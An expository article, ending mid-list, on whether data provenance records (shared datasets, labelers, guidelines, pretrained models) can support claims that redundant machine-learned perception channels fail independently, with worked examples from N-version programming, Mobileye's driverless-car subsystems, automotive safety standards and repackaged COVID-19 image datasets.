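# Data provenance records as evidence that two machine-learned systems are independent

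## What it means to claim that two trained systems fail independently

Data provenance means where data came from and who did what to it, such as who filmed the street scenes in a training set, who drew the boxes around the pedestrians, and which written instructions those people followed. Developers keep provenance records for copyright, privacy and debugging, among other reasons. The records also have a less familiar use in safety engineering, where designers often give two machine-learned systems the same job so that one can cover for the other. A car may have two pedestrian detectors and brake if either one finds somebody. The safety argument for such a pair usually includes an independence claim, meaning that the two systems, called channels, fail together no more often than the product of their separate failure rates. If both channels learned from the same pictures, or from labels by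 the same people, they may well miss the same pedestrians and so fail together more often than the claim allows. Provenance records are one of the few places where an assessor can look for such shared sources.

### What duplication buys

Pairing systems so that one can cover for the other's failure is much older than machine learning. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. One runs about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The other is hard-wired and much simpler. If two channels each fail once in a thousand demands, and do so independently, both fail together once in a million, and nobody has to demonstrate one-in-a-million reliability for any single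 system. Littlewood and Rushby warn that independence is not safe to assume, and that the true joint failure rate is generally higher.

Showing that a system is safe would take much less testing if it had two channels that failed independently. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimated how many labeled camera frames would be needed to show by direct testing that automated perception is safer than a human driver. Their most favorable estimate was 1.5 trillion. With two independent channels, tested separately, the number falls to about 52 million. But if the channels' failures have a correlation of just 0.01 (where 0 is what independence gives and 1 means failing on exactly the same inputs), it rises to about 37 billion.

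Designers often leave the assumption of independent failure unstated. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, call it "typically implicit", and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes the same observation about the algorithms that merge camera, lidar and radar data. Identical copies are the extreme case of dependence. Ashmore et al. recount that the Ariane 5 rocket lost in 1996 carried two inertial reference units with the same hardware and software. A number overflowed, the backup shut down, and a moment later the active unit shut down for the same reason. Two copies of one neural network would be no better. Two networks from separate training runs fall somewhere between identical copies and true independence.

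### The covariance term

Take an input at random. Write A = 1 if channel A fails on it and A = 0 if it does not, and define B the same way for the other channel. The covariance of A and B is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = pA · pB + Cov(A, B)

where pA and pB are the separate failure rates. This is bookkeeping, and it holds for any two channels whatever. The independence claim amounts to saying that the last term is zero or negative.

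Suppose two detectors each miss 1 object in 1,000. If their misses have zero covariance, they both miss the same object once in a million. Now suppose that 1% of objects belong to a class that both detectors learned badly, such as people in wheelchairs, and that each detector misses 5% of that class, with misses independent within the class. The class then contributes 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 25 joint misses per million objects, and all other objects add about a quarter of a miss. The joint rate is therefore about 25 in a million, which makes the coincident-failure ratio (joint failures observed divided by joint failures expected under independence) about 25.

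The correlation coefficient for this pair is only 0.024, which most people would round to zero. The second detector is still well worth having, since one detector alone misses 1,000 objects per million and the pair misses 25. However, the designer can no longer claim a miss rate of one in a million in the safety case.

If A is instead bad at wheelchairs and B at some other 1% of objects, with all the rates as before, the two systems miss the same object about 0.76 times per million, slightly less often than if they failed independently. The joint failure rate depends on whether the weak spots overlap, which can't be determined from the two average failure rates.

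Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general theory for ordinary programs. They imagined the whole population of programmers who might write software to a given specification. For each input x they defined an intensity θ(x), the proportion of that population whose programs fail on x. Pick two programs at random, by writers who had no contact. On a given x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs this comes to

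P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ has the same value for practically every input. So separately written programs fail independently, on average, only when no input is harder than any other, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They illustrate this with two similar coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. When both coins are tossed under the same randomly chosen condition, both land tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% for independent coins, although neither coin affects the other. The gap can be much larger. In one of their hypothetical populations, where the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, five programs voting by majority improve on a single program by about two orders of magnitude, while the independence formula predicts an improvement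 of more than five.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known experiment on the question. Twenty-seven students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in Irvine, California, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide whether a set of radar echoes justified launching an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

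Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, by the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The table of joint failures also shows that one Virginia program failed on 323 inputs and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If those two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3.

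Knight and Leveson found in the code that programmers working separately had made the same mistakes. For instance, more than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had debugged. They warned that their result holds for one small problem and might not apply to others, and that it does not make redundancy useless.

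Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, with AI coding agents as the programmers. Forty-eight programs passed the acceptance tests. At least two of them failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Many of the faulty programs computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle enclosing them, which the specification requires. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues list the specification, the language models' training text and overlapping model lineages among the things their programmers had in common. For the students of 1986, they list the specification and a shared university curriculum.

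The effect also appears in perception systems, even when they use different sensors. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recorded drives and noted whether each detector found each of 187,544 labeled objects. Their percentages are enough to calculate the covariance.

| Distance | Camera detector missed | Lidar detector missed | Both missed, if independent | Both missed, observed | Coincident-failure ratio | Correlation |
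|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 1.46 | 0.40 |
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 1.78 | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 1.50 | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 1.32 | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 1.22 | 0.51 |

Distance makes objects hard for both sensors, but the dependence remains even within a distance band. The last two columns move in opposite directions, so an assessor who reads only one of the two measures could rank the bands either way. The ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger of the two miss rates, so it cannot be large when both detectors miss most objects.

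These counts don't show why both detectors missed the same objects. The objects may have been small or mostly hidden, so that any two detectors would have missed them. Or the two detectors may have learned the same mistake. Telling these explanations apart requires information about how the detectors were developed.

### Lineage graphs and common ancestors

Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does "Diversity" in Development Reduce Common Failures*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to teams that do not work in perfect isolation. They drew the development of two programs as a network, with nodes for things like the wording of the specification, later clarifications and the test cases, and arrows for what affected what. A lineage graph does something similar for trained systems. It is a record of provenance as a network whose nodes are datasets, people, instructions, tools and models, and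 whose links say what came from what. A common ancestor is any node from which both channels descend, at whatever distance. (Automotive safety standards have a broader term, coupling factor, for any shared feature that can make two elements fail together.)

Several kinds of ancestor matter for trained systems:

- Source data. If both training sets draw on the same images, or on the same fleet of cars in the same cities, both are short of the same rare objects.
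- Labelers and their employers. One person's habits can end up in two datasets. A labeling company also trains its staff and checks their work, so two teams who never meet can pick up the same habits from it.
- Labeling guidelines, the written instructions that tell annotators what to mark and how to settle doubtful cases. If a guideline tells them to skip any pedestrian with less than a fifth of the body in view, every detector that learns from those labels learns to treat such people as background.
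- Labeling tools. Some tools run an existing detector first and let a human correct its boxes. Objects that the detector missed are easy for a hurried human to miss as well.
- Pretrained models. Developers often start from a network that somebody else trained on a large general collection, and then adjust it to their own task. Whatever the first network failed to learn may carry over.

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten letters and on photographs of ten kinds of object. When both networks in a pair learned from the same images, the correlation of their errors was 0.71 to 0.74. When they learned from disjoint halves of the dataset, it was still 0.57 to 0.66. Giving the two networks different architectures or different starting weights hardly changed the correlation. The disjoint halves came from one collection with one labeling process, so the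 networks still had common ancestors one step further back.

Splitting the data lowered the correlation between the networks' errors, but the networks were also less accurate, and the reported figures imply that the pairs still failed together at least as often. If the two networks in a pair are treated as equally accurate, the covariance identity gives a joint error rate on letters of about 6.5% with either shared or separate images. On the photographs, the rate rises from about 22% with shared images to about 26% with separate ones.

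### What a blank entry means

An assessor who uses a lineage graph to support an independence claim has to show that no node is upstream of both channels. This requires complete records, because a dataset missing from them could be one the channels share. Showing that the channels have a common ancestor is much easier, since one shared dataset is enough even if the records are otherwise patchy.

Logicians and database designers distinguish two ways of reading a record with something missing. Under the closed-world reading, anything not on record is assumed false. People read a railway timetable this way, so if it lists no train at 3:15, they conclude that there isn't one. Under the open-world reading, anything not on record is unknown. A guest book should be read this way because many guests never sign.

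Suppose the "pretrained model" field in the record for detector B is empty. The developers may have started from random weights, or an engineer may have downloaded a popular network three years ago without anyone recording it. An assessor who takes the blank to mean "none" is mistaking missing information for a statement that no pretrained model was used. An entry that reads "none, trained from random weights" and names someone in a position to know is such a statement, and it could turn out to be false. Some inventory formats have a field for declaring whether a list is complete. Without such a declaration, or some other good reason to trust the list, only the open-world reading is safe, in which anything not listed is treated as unknown.

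The problem gets worse further upstream. A pretrained model has its own training data, that data had its own labelers, and the developer of B may not know who they were. Suppose each channel has 20 upstream nodes, and each node's record has a 95% chance of being complete. If the gaps occur independently (a questionable assumption here), the chance that all 40 records across both channels are complete is about 13%.

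### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The absence of a common ancestor in the records does not entail that the channels fail independently. One reason is that the records are incomplete, but even perfect records would not be enough to establish independence.

Salako and Strigini's theory makes this precise. Let θA(x) now stand for the probability that a development process like A's produces a channel that fails on input x, and likewise θB(x). Averaging Salako and Strigini's result over all inputs splits the covariance in two:

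P(both fail) = pA · pB + Cov(θA, θB) + the average, over inputs, of the covariance due to common influences

The last term covers accidents in a shared ancestor that push both channels the same way, such as a labeling contractor who misread the rule about strollers. If the channels have no common ancestors, this term is zero, but the middle term is not. The middle term measures how far the inputs that are hard for one process are also hard for the other. A dark, rainy street is hard to see even for systems built by teams on different continents. In the network that Salako and Strigini draw for perfectly isolated teams, the two failures still have one common ancestor, the input. Shared difficulties don't have to come from physics. If two companies film in different countries and neither happens to film a wheelchair at night, their datasets have the same gap even though they share no node.

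Systems with a common origin also do not necessarily fail together. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several types of image classifier on the same dataset of photographs. Similar types made strongly correlated errors, but the errors of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had only weak to moderate correlations with the rest. A common influence can even make a pair of systems more reliable. Salako and Strigini give the example of a specification error that somebody corrects for both programming teams. The correction may introduce a shared misunderstanding, but it also removes a likely cause of failure from both programs, so the pair may be more reliable than if neither team had been told.

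Measuring joint failures directly, instead of relying on provenance, takes a lot of data. Zero joint misses in 100,000 test objects would show, at 95% confidence, only that the joint rate is below about 30 in a million, which does not rule out the wheelchair case above. Getting the bound down to one in a million takes about three million objects with no joint misses. Gottschalk and colleagues concluded more generally that proving the correlation is low enough takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly, which redundancy was supposed to make unnecessary.

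The provenance of the test set also matters. If the people who labeled the test images followed the same guideline as the people who labeled the training images, pedestrians that the guideline excludes have no boxes in either set. Both detectors ignore those pedestrians, but the test counts no misses. The shared guideline can therefore cause joint failures and also keep them out of the measured joint failure rate, and only the provenance of the test labels would reveal this.

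A lineage graph is most useful for deciding what to test. If two detectors share a guideline that is vague about wheelchairs, the assessor can collect examples of wheelchairs and have people who never saw that guideline label them. In the worked example, testing 10,000 objects from the badly learned class would produce about 25 joint misses, while random sampling would take a million objects to produce as many.

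## Mobileye's two perception subsystems and the automotive safety standards

Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells chips, cameras and software to carmakers, has published a claim that the two perception subsystems in its planned driverless cars are independent. One subsystem uses only cameras, and the other uses only radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). According to Mobileye, the chance of missing a critical object is then "the product of missing the object in each subsystem separately". Multiplying the two chances is correct only if the covariance of the misses is zero.

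Many developers merge their sensors' data into a single model of the car's surroundings. Mobileye argues in *True Redundancy* that sensors in such a design complement one another but do not back one another up. Each of Mobileye's own subsystems has to detect everything and build a full model by itself. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two separate fleets of development cars, one without radar or lidar and the other without cameras. Amnon Shashua, the chief executive, compares the result to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. The phones are unlikely to crash together partly because different companies wrote their operating systems, whereas Mobileye develops both of its subsystems.

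Apart from safety, the main benefit Mobileye draws from the claim is less testing. Mobileye estimates that validation takes only tens of thousands of hours of data, whereas a design that merges the sensors first would need hundreds of millions of hours, and again after every software update. The 2020 post puts the latter figure at "millions" of hours, so Mobileye's estimates of the saving differ. The redundancy is also a selling point. Awan (2025) reported that a large carmaker had chosen Mobileye's imaging radar, which provides redundancy for the cameras, for cars that are to drive themselves at highway speeds from 2028.

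### Approximate independence and the constant c

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the formal version of the argument. Their goal is at most one accident from a sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. They estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours. Testing this goal directly would take more than a billion hours of recordings, or about a year of driving by 3.3 million cars.

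To avoid this, they propose three subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. A subsystem can make two kinds of serious mistake. It can miss a danger, or it can report a danger that does not exist, which they call a ghost. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not assume that these mistakes are fully independent. They call two failure events r₁ and r₂ "one side c-approximate independent" if

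P(r₁ and r₂) ≤ c · P(r₁) · P(r₂)

The definition caps the coincident-failure ratio at c. It sets no lower limit, so two subsystems that fail together less often than chance would predict also satisfy it. With c = 1, it is the ordinary independence claim.

Suppose that each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p. The majority misses it only if at least two of the three subsystems do. There are three possible pairs, and each pair misses together with probability at most cp², so the majority misses with probability at most 3cp². The same holds for ghosts, which gives a total of 6cp². To get this down to one in a billion with c = 1, each subsystem may make each kind of mistake about once in 77,000 hours. This explains why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think a dataset on the order of 10⁵ hours is enough, instead of 10⁹. They leave the value of c open, but the requirement is easy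 to work out for other values:

| c | Hours each subsystem must average between mistakes of one kind |
|---|---|
| 1 | 77,000 |
| 10 | 245,000 |
| 100 | 775,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 million |

(Demonstrating any of these rates with 95% confidence takes about three times as many hours, with no mistakes at all.)

In the table, the requirement grows only with the square root of c, but c may not stay constant as the subsystems improve. If two subsystems both fail at rate p and their failures have correlation ρ, the coincident-failure ratio c is 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p. At a fixed correlation, this ratio grows as failures become rarer. For subsystems that each fail once in 77,000 hours, a correlation of 0.01 gives a ratio of about 775. To meet the one-in-a-billion goal at that correlation, each subsystem would have to go 60 million hours between failures.

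The reliability each subsystem needs depends heavily on whether the ratio or the correlation stays the same from common failures to rare ones. In the data from Cao and colleagues, a camera detector and a lidar detector had a ratio of 1.78 and a correlation of 0.16 for objects within ten meters. If the ratio stays the same, each subsystem needs to average about 103,000 hours between mistakes, and Mobileye's argument holds up well. If the correlation stays the same, each needs about 960 million hours, and redundancy lowers the requirement by almost nothing. Those detectors missed more than 15% of nearby objects, and many of the misses were presumably harmless, while Mobileye counts only perception errors that inevitably lead to a crash. The data therefore can't show which extrapolation is right, and the truth could easily lie in between.

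Testing each subsystem separately measures p but not c. Measuring c means counting joint failures, which requires the testing that redundancy was supposed to replace. In practice, c has to be estimated from knowledge of how the subsystems work and how Mobileye built them.

A less ambitious safety goal makes the argument much less sensitive to c. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, ask that a self-driving system fail no more often than human drivers and avoid unreasonable risks. If the first requirement meant one sensing accident per million hours, a correlation of 0.01 would be tolerable, because each subsystem would need only about 60,000 hours between mistakes. However, perception errors alone would then account for all the accidents the requirement allows.

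The number of subsystems also matters, because two that disagree have no majority. If the car brakes whenever either one reports a danger, the chance of a miss is the product of their miss rates, but the chance of a ghost is roughly the sum of their ghost rates. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a set of investor slides by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, returns to three sensors and extends the voting rule to questions without a yes-or-no answer, such as where the lane is. A primary system proposes an answer and a guardian system checks it. If the guardian rejects the answer, the car uses a third system, the fallback. The final answer can only be wrong if at least two of the three systems fail, so its error rate is again proportional to the square of the individual rates. The slides include the condition that the failures must be independent.

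### Thirty thousand times thirty thousand hours

In 2018, Ars Technica criticized a simpler version of the calculation (the article is available as MacSurfer's *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars*). Mobileye had argued that if each of two subsystems makes a serious error less than once in 30,000 hours, the combination makes one less than once in 30,000 × 30,000 hours, or about a billion. Ars Technica objected that a situation that causes a camera error may be more likely than average to cause a lidar error too. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had praised Mobileye for laying out its assumptions, but he doubted the assumption that the errors are independent. "Someone will have to demonstrate they are true in practice, not just assume them," he said. The industry analyst Sam Abuelsamid added that the software that merges the two subsystems can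 also have bugs, which the multiplication doesn't account for.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. It treats every hour as a single trial, so a camera error at 3:05 and a lidar error at 3:50 count as a joint failure. If errors last less than a minute, one-minute trials are more appropriate, and the same error rates give one joint failure in 54 billion hours. But that lower rate holds only if the errors are independent. Suppose 1% of each subsystem's errors have a cause that makes the other subsystem fail at the same moment. Then both fail together about once in 3 million hours, which is 300 times the rate Mobileye gets by multiplying, whatever the length of a trial.

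Mobileye's case for independence is based mostly on the physics of the sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that radar works well in bad weather but that irrelevant metal objects can confuse it, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but differently. A camera may miss an object, whereas lidar may report a ghost (an object that isn't there) because its pulses bounce off particles in the air. The analysis treats misses and ghosts separately, so these errors don't coincide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also expect the car to slow down in heavy fog, since a sensor that reports dangers everywhere forces it to drive defensively.

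This is a good argument that c is lower for a camera and a radar than for two cameras. It is weaker for a camera and a lidar. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) notes that lidar measurements are sparse and that lidar may fail to detect small objects properly. Cameras also have difficulty with small objects at long range.

The argument for independence covers only the sensors. Software recognizes pedestrians in the radar and camera data, and much of this software was trained on labeled examples. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe each subsystem as "engineered independently", but their defense of approximate independence does not mention training data or labels.

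### Experiments with different views of the same object

In work at the University of Wuppertal, Gottschalk and colleagues, whose pairs of image classifiers were described earlier, also tested how much different inputs reduce the errors that trained networks share. In the experiments with pairs, every network learned from only half of the available training images, so that networks sharing images would not have twice as much data as networks trained on separate ones. Even the most diverse pairs, which differed in training images, architecture and the method for choosing starting weights, had error correlations of around 0.6, and statistical tests rejected independence for every combination.

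They then checked whether image difficulty could explain this. They sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were and computed the correlation within each group. For the most diverse pairs, the correlation was about 0.25 in the group where the networks were least certain and 0.99 or higher in the group where they were most certain. When two networks that never saw the same training image both confidently reject the official label, the label may be wrong. If it is, the test records a joint failure even though both networks were right. Wrong test labels can thus make two networks look more dependent than they are, whereas a shared guideline hides joint failures.

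Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to remove the dependence during training by penalizing each network for favoring the other's wrong answers. With a very strong penalty, the correlation on letters fell below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from 91% to 72%. The pair performed best with a mild penalty, which gave a correlation of around 0.5 and a combined accuracy almost one percentage point higher than with no penalty.

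The experiment closest to Mobileye's situation used three-dimensional versions of handwritten digits. Five networks each looked at the same digit from a different angle, flattened into a two-dimensional picture. For comparison, there were also groups of five networks that all saw identical pictures of letters. The published accuracy figures are enough to work out how often all five networks were wrong, and how often they would have been wrong if independent:

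| | Five networks, identical pictures of letters | Five networks, different views of digits |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate of one network | 9% | 25% |
| Average correlation of errors | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| All five wrong, if independent | 0.0006% | 0.09% |
| All five wrong, observed | 4% | 3% |

The networks with different views were individually much worse, yet all five failed together slightly less often. That supports Mobileye's idea of splitting perception by sensor. But these networks still failed together about 30 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two columns come from different tasks, so the comparison is only rough.

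Five views of one digit are a poor substitute for a camera and a radar, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their findings do not carry over directly to physically different sensors. Real sensors may well do better. But the experiment includes shared labels, which the physical argument leaves out. All five views of a digit carry the same label, so if somebody labels a badly written 7 as a 1, all five networks train on the wrong label.

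### What Mobileye has published about its data and labels

On its safety page, Mobileye claims that people may reasonably disagree about driving decisions, but that any two people would agree on whether there is a car in front of the vehicle. This is true for a car straight ahead in daylight, but agreement is less certain for a pedestrian 80 meters away with one shoulder showing behind a van, or for a child sitting in a cargo bike. Annotators need a labeling guideline for these cases, and if both subsystems learn from labels that follow the same guideline, they learn the same answers for them.

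In an announcement for the 2022 CES trade show, Mobileye described more than 200 petabytes of driving footage, equivalent to 16 million one-minute clips from 25 years of driving. Automatic systems and more than 2,500 specialized annotators label the footage. An in-house search engine finds rare scenes, such as a tractor covered in snow, which engineers can use for further training. The announcement names no labeling guidelines and gives no breakdown by subsystem, so it doesn't show whether the two share annotators or whether the search engine selects training scenes for both.

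The two development fleets could have given the subsystems separate source data, but the 2020 post presents the fleets as a way to ensure that each subsystem can drive on its own and doesn't mention which recordings were used for training. The radar-lidar subsystem may have been trained only on its own fleet's recordings, or on a pool that also includes recordings from cars with every sensor.

The slides by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe Auto Ground Truth, a Mobileye system that labels recordings after the drive. This is easier than recognizing objects on the road, because the system also has the later frames. If a van hides a pedestrian for two seconds, the system can use the frames from before and after. It can also label an object at close range and then track it back to when it was far away. The slides suggest using a powerful and expensive sensor for this, such as a 360° lidar.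 Mobileye first trains a large model on unlabeled data and then refines it with a smaller number of labels. Elsewhere, the slides describe a single large "teacher" network that trains smaller "student" networks for the company's various products.

Either the labeling system or the teacher could be a common ancestor of the two subsystems, but the slides don't show how the radar-lidar subsystem gets its labels or whether its networks are among the teacher's students. A shared labeling system would not necessarily be harmful overall. Labels made with knowledge of the future are probably more complete than labels from single frames, so both subsystems might miss fewer objects. The risk is that objects the labeling system fails to recognize at any distance would be missing from both subsystems' training labels, even with better tracking.

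A small mathematical example in the same slides shows how easily label errors drop out of the analysis. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz model radar, lidar and camera as three sources that each report the true answer y, with an independent random error in each. Training a system for each source separately and then taking a majority vote brings the error rate down to the order of ε², where ε is the error rate of one source. But all three systems learn from the true y. Suppose instead that the labels are always wrong for some recognizable kind of object, which makes up a fraction δ of cases. Three accurate learners will all reproduce the wrong answer, and the vote will be wrong in roughly δ of cases however small ε is. (Random label errors matter much less, because they tend to average out over many examples.)

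In its public material, Mobileye does not name the labeling guidelines for either subsystem or say whether the two share any annotators, labeling tools or pretrained models. Under the open-world reading, all of this is unknown. Mobileye may have detailed internal records and good answers to all of these questions, but a reader of its public claim can check only the part of the argument about physics.

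### How labels cross from one sensor to another

Published methods for labeling radar data show why this matters. People can easily draw a box around a pedestrian in a photograph, but raw radar data is often a plot of signal strength by distance and speed, which is very hard to interpret. Developers therefore have a strong reason to take the labels from another sensor.

Grimm, Fei and colleagues (2022), in *Warping of Radar Data into Camera Image for Cross-Modal Supervision*, most of whom worked at the car-parts supplier HELLA, describe one such method in detail:

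1. A car records camera, lidar and radar data at the same time.
2. An existing vision network outlines the objects in the camera image. The one in this project had learned from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and the team kept only five of its classes: pedestrians, cars, trucks, bicycles and motorbikes.
3. Software estimates the distance and motion of every pixel in the camera image, which makes it possible to match each pixel to a place in the radar plot.
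4. The radar network makes a prediction. The software maps this prediction into the camera image and compares it with the vision network's labels, and the difference becomes the error signal that adjusts the radar network.

After training, the radar network can run without a camera, but what it treats as a pedestrian still depends on what the vision network recognized during training. For example, the radar may receive a clear echo from a person in dark clothes at night while the vision network finds nobody in the image, so the training label is "background". If this happens consistently, the radar network learns to disregard such echoes. The car would then lose part of the radar's advantage in the dark, and the two channels could miss the same people even though the radar sensor received their echoes.

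Grimm and colleagues use techniques to make training more robust to wrong labels. These should help with scattered mistakes, but consistent ones are probably harder to remove because nothing in the labels distinguishes them from the truth.

Other teams have taken radar labels from lidar, cameras or a mixture of sensors. In one case that Grimm and colleagues review, the automatic labels matched human classifications 72% of the time and saved a lot of labeling work. *Using Light Detection and Ranging (LIDAR) to Train Camera and Imaging Radar* (Brunner, Gowaikar and colleagues, 2022), a patent from the chipmaker Qualcomm, covers using lidar to train both camera and radar networks. In the claims, as USPTO.report reproduces them, software finds an object in the lidar data, draws a three-dimensional box around it, and projects the box onto the matching camera or radar frame. A camera network and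 a radar network trained this way would have the lidar software as a common ancestor. The patent is not evidence that any car on the road uses the method.

Labels can also pass through a common checking tool. Abbaspour and colleagues, who also work at Qualcomm, describe a pipeline in which one network labels data using camera and lidar input. A second system, built on the general-purpose vision models SAM and OpenCLIP, then looks for labeling errors. If two teams used this second system on separate datasets, the same kinds of error could survive in both.

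A transfer of labels would weaken Mobileye's claim only if it made the camera subsystem and the radar-lidar subsystem more alike. For that to happen, labels would have to pass between the two or reach both from one outside source. If lidar supplied labels for radar, the transfer would stay inside the radar-lidar subsystem. No public document shows that Mobileye uses the methods from HELLA or Qualcomm. The closest known example is the 360° lidar in Mobileye's own labeling system, which would matter if the resulting labels train the camera subsystem.

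### What the automotive standards require

Car engineers already have a procedure for finding shared causes of failure. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements from A (least strict) to D (strictest). Part 9 lets designers meet a strict requirement with two redundant elements that each meet a less strict one, such as two at grade B instead of one at grade D, as long as the two are sufficiently independent.

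To justify this, the designers carry out a dependent failure analysis. They look for single causes that could make both elements fail, and for ways a failure of one could spread to the other. Typical coupling factors are a shared power supply, a shared input signal, components of the same type, and a development mistake that affects both elements. The designers either remove each plausible factor or add a measure that limits its effect. The analysis relies mostly on engineering judgment and does not produce a value for c.

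A labeling guideline that both teams followed would count as a coupling factor under this procedure. But Part 9 deals with vehicle electronics and software in general and does not mention labelers or labeling guidelines. An analyst who doesn't think of them could check the power supplies, wiring and processors, find nothing in common, and conclude that two detectors with the same labelers are independent.

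ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles*, 2024) extends ISO 26262 to AI. It has a clause on data and an annex on the gaps that machine learning exposes in ISO 26262. According to its introduction, AI applications in cars vary too much for detailed requirements, so the document focuses on principles for building a safety argument for each project.

According to Abbaspour and colleagues, under the specification's part on data, developers derive requirements for a dataset from the safety requirements and the conditions in which the car will drive. They decide how to collect the data and what to record about it, such as weather, location and sensor calibration. Then they collect the data and label it using defined processes, methods and tools. Afterwards they check the dataset against its requirements and keep it up to date. The specification also lists properties that a dataset should have, including completeness,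 representativeness and traceability, which here mainly means linking each requirement to the work that implements and tests it. A developer who did all this thoroughly would have a good record of how each dataset came about, including the labeling guideline.

Another property on the list is independence, which Abbaspour and colleagues define as the absence of information leaks between datasets through their sources or collection methods. Their examples of violations are neighboring video frames split between the training and test sets, and data that comes entirely from the same streets in the same weather. The requirement is meant to prevent a system from getting an inflated test score on material it has practically seen before. It does not make two channels independent of each other, because two detectors could have learned from the same training set even if each one's test set is independent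 of that training set.

Neither standard appears to require a comparison of labelers or guidelines across channels. This is tentative for ISO/PAS 8800, because ISO sells the full text and the free preview contains only the contents list and introduction. None of the headings refers to such a comparison, and Abbaspour and colleagues do not mention one, but the clauses on dataset safety analysis or system architecture could still require it.

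The usual methods of safety analysis could easily take shared data provenance into account. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend one of these methods, fault tree analysis, for datasets. The analyst starts from an accident and works backward to its possible causes. For a car with two detectors, the tree branches at "pedestrian not detected", which requires both "camera subsystem misses" and "radar-lidar subsystem misses". If one labeling guideline appears as a cause under both branches, a single bad rule is enough to cause both misses, and the second detector offers no protection against it. The analyst can draw the tree this way only if the records show that both teams used the guideline. If one team's files refer to "pedestrian rules, version 3" and the other team's labels came from a contractor whose instructions nobody kept, a shared guideline will look like two unrelated causes.

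## Medical and surveillance image collections that were repackaged under new names

People can lose track of a whole dataset's history, just as they can with a labeling guideline. Outsiders cannot trace Mobileye's recordings, which are private, but they can trace public image collections through research papers and download pages. Researchers who did this found datasets with different names, hosts and authors that contained the same pictures.

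### "Frankenstein" datasets

In 2020, hundreds of research teams trained systems to recognize COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. Public images of the new disease were scarce, so many teams drew on the same few collections. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed this research in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021. They found 2,212 papers, of which 415 looked relevant. After setting aside papers that did not document their methods well enough for others to reproduce them, they had 61 left. (The journal version counts 62, the number that *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images* gives.)

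Roberts and colleagues concluded that none of the systems was fit for clinical use. Many teams had trained on too few images, and 47 of the 61 papers tested their systems only on data from the same source as the training data. About half the papers used public datasets, often with little attention to where the images originally came from.

Some of these public datasets were what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein" datasets, which are assembled from other datasets and redistributed under a new name. In one case, the makers combined several datasets without realizing that one of them already contained another. Researchers who use such collections can train and test on the same images while believing that they come from separate sources.

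This happened in one of the 61 papers. Gueguim Kana and three co-authors trained a diagnostic tool on two public datasets and reported 99% accuracy on a third, the COVID-19 Radiography Database from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets. They presented this as external validation, which means a test on data from a different source, but the Kaggle dataset already contained both training datasets. Roberts and colleagues found that the other 12 papers with external validation had used separate test data.

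### Following one chain of X-rays

The chain behind this mistake starts with doctors who post interesting cases online:

1. Radiologists publish X-rays on Radiopaedia, a reference site, and on the website of the Italian Society of Medical and Interventional Radiology (SIRM).
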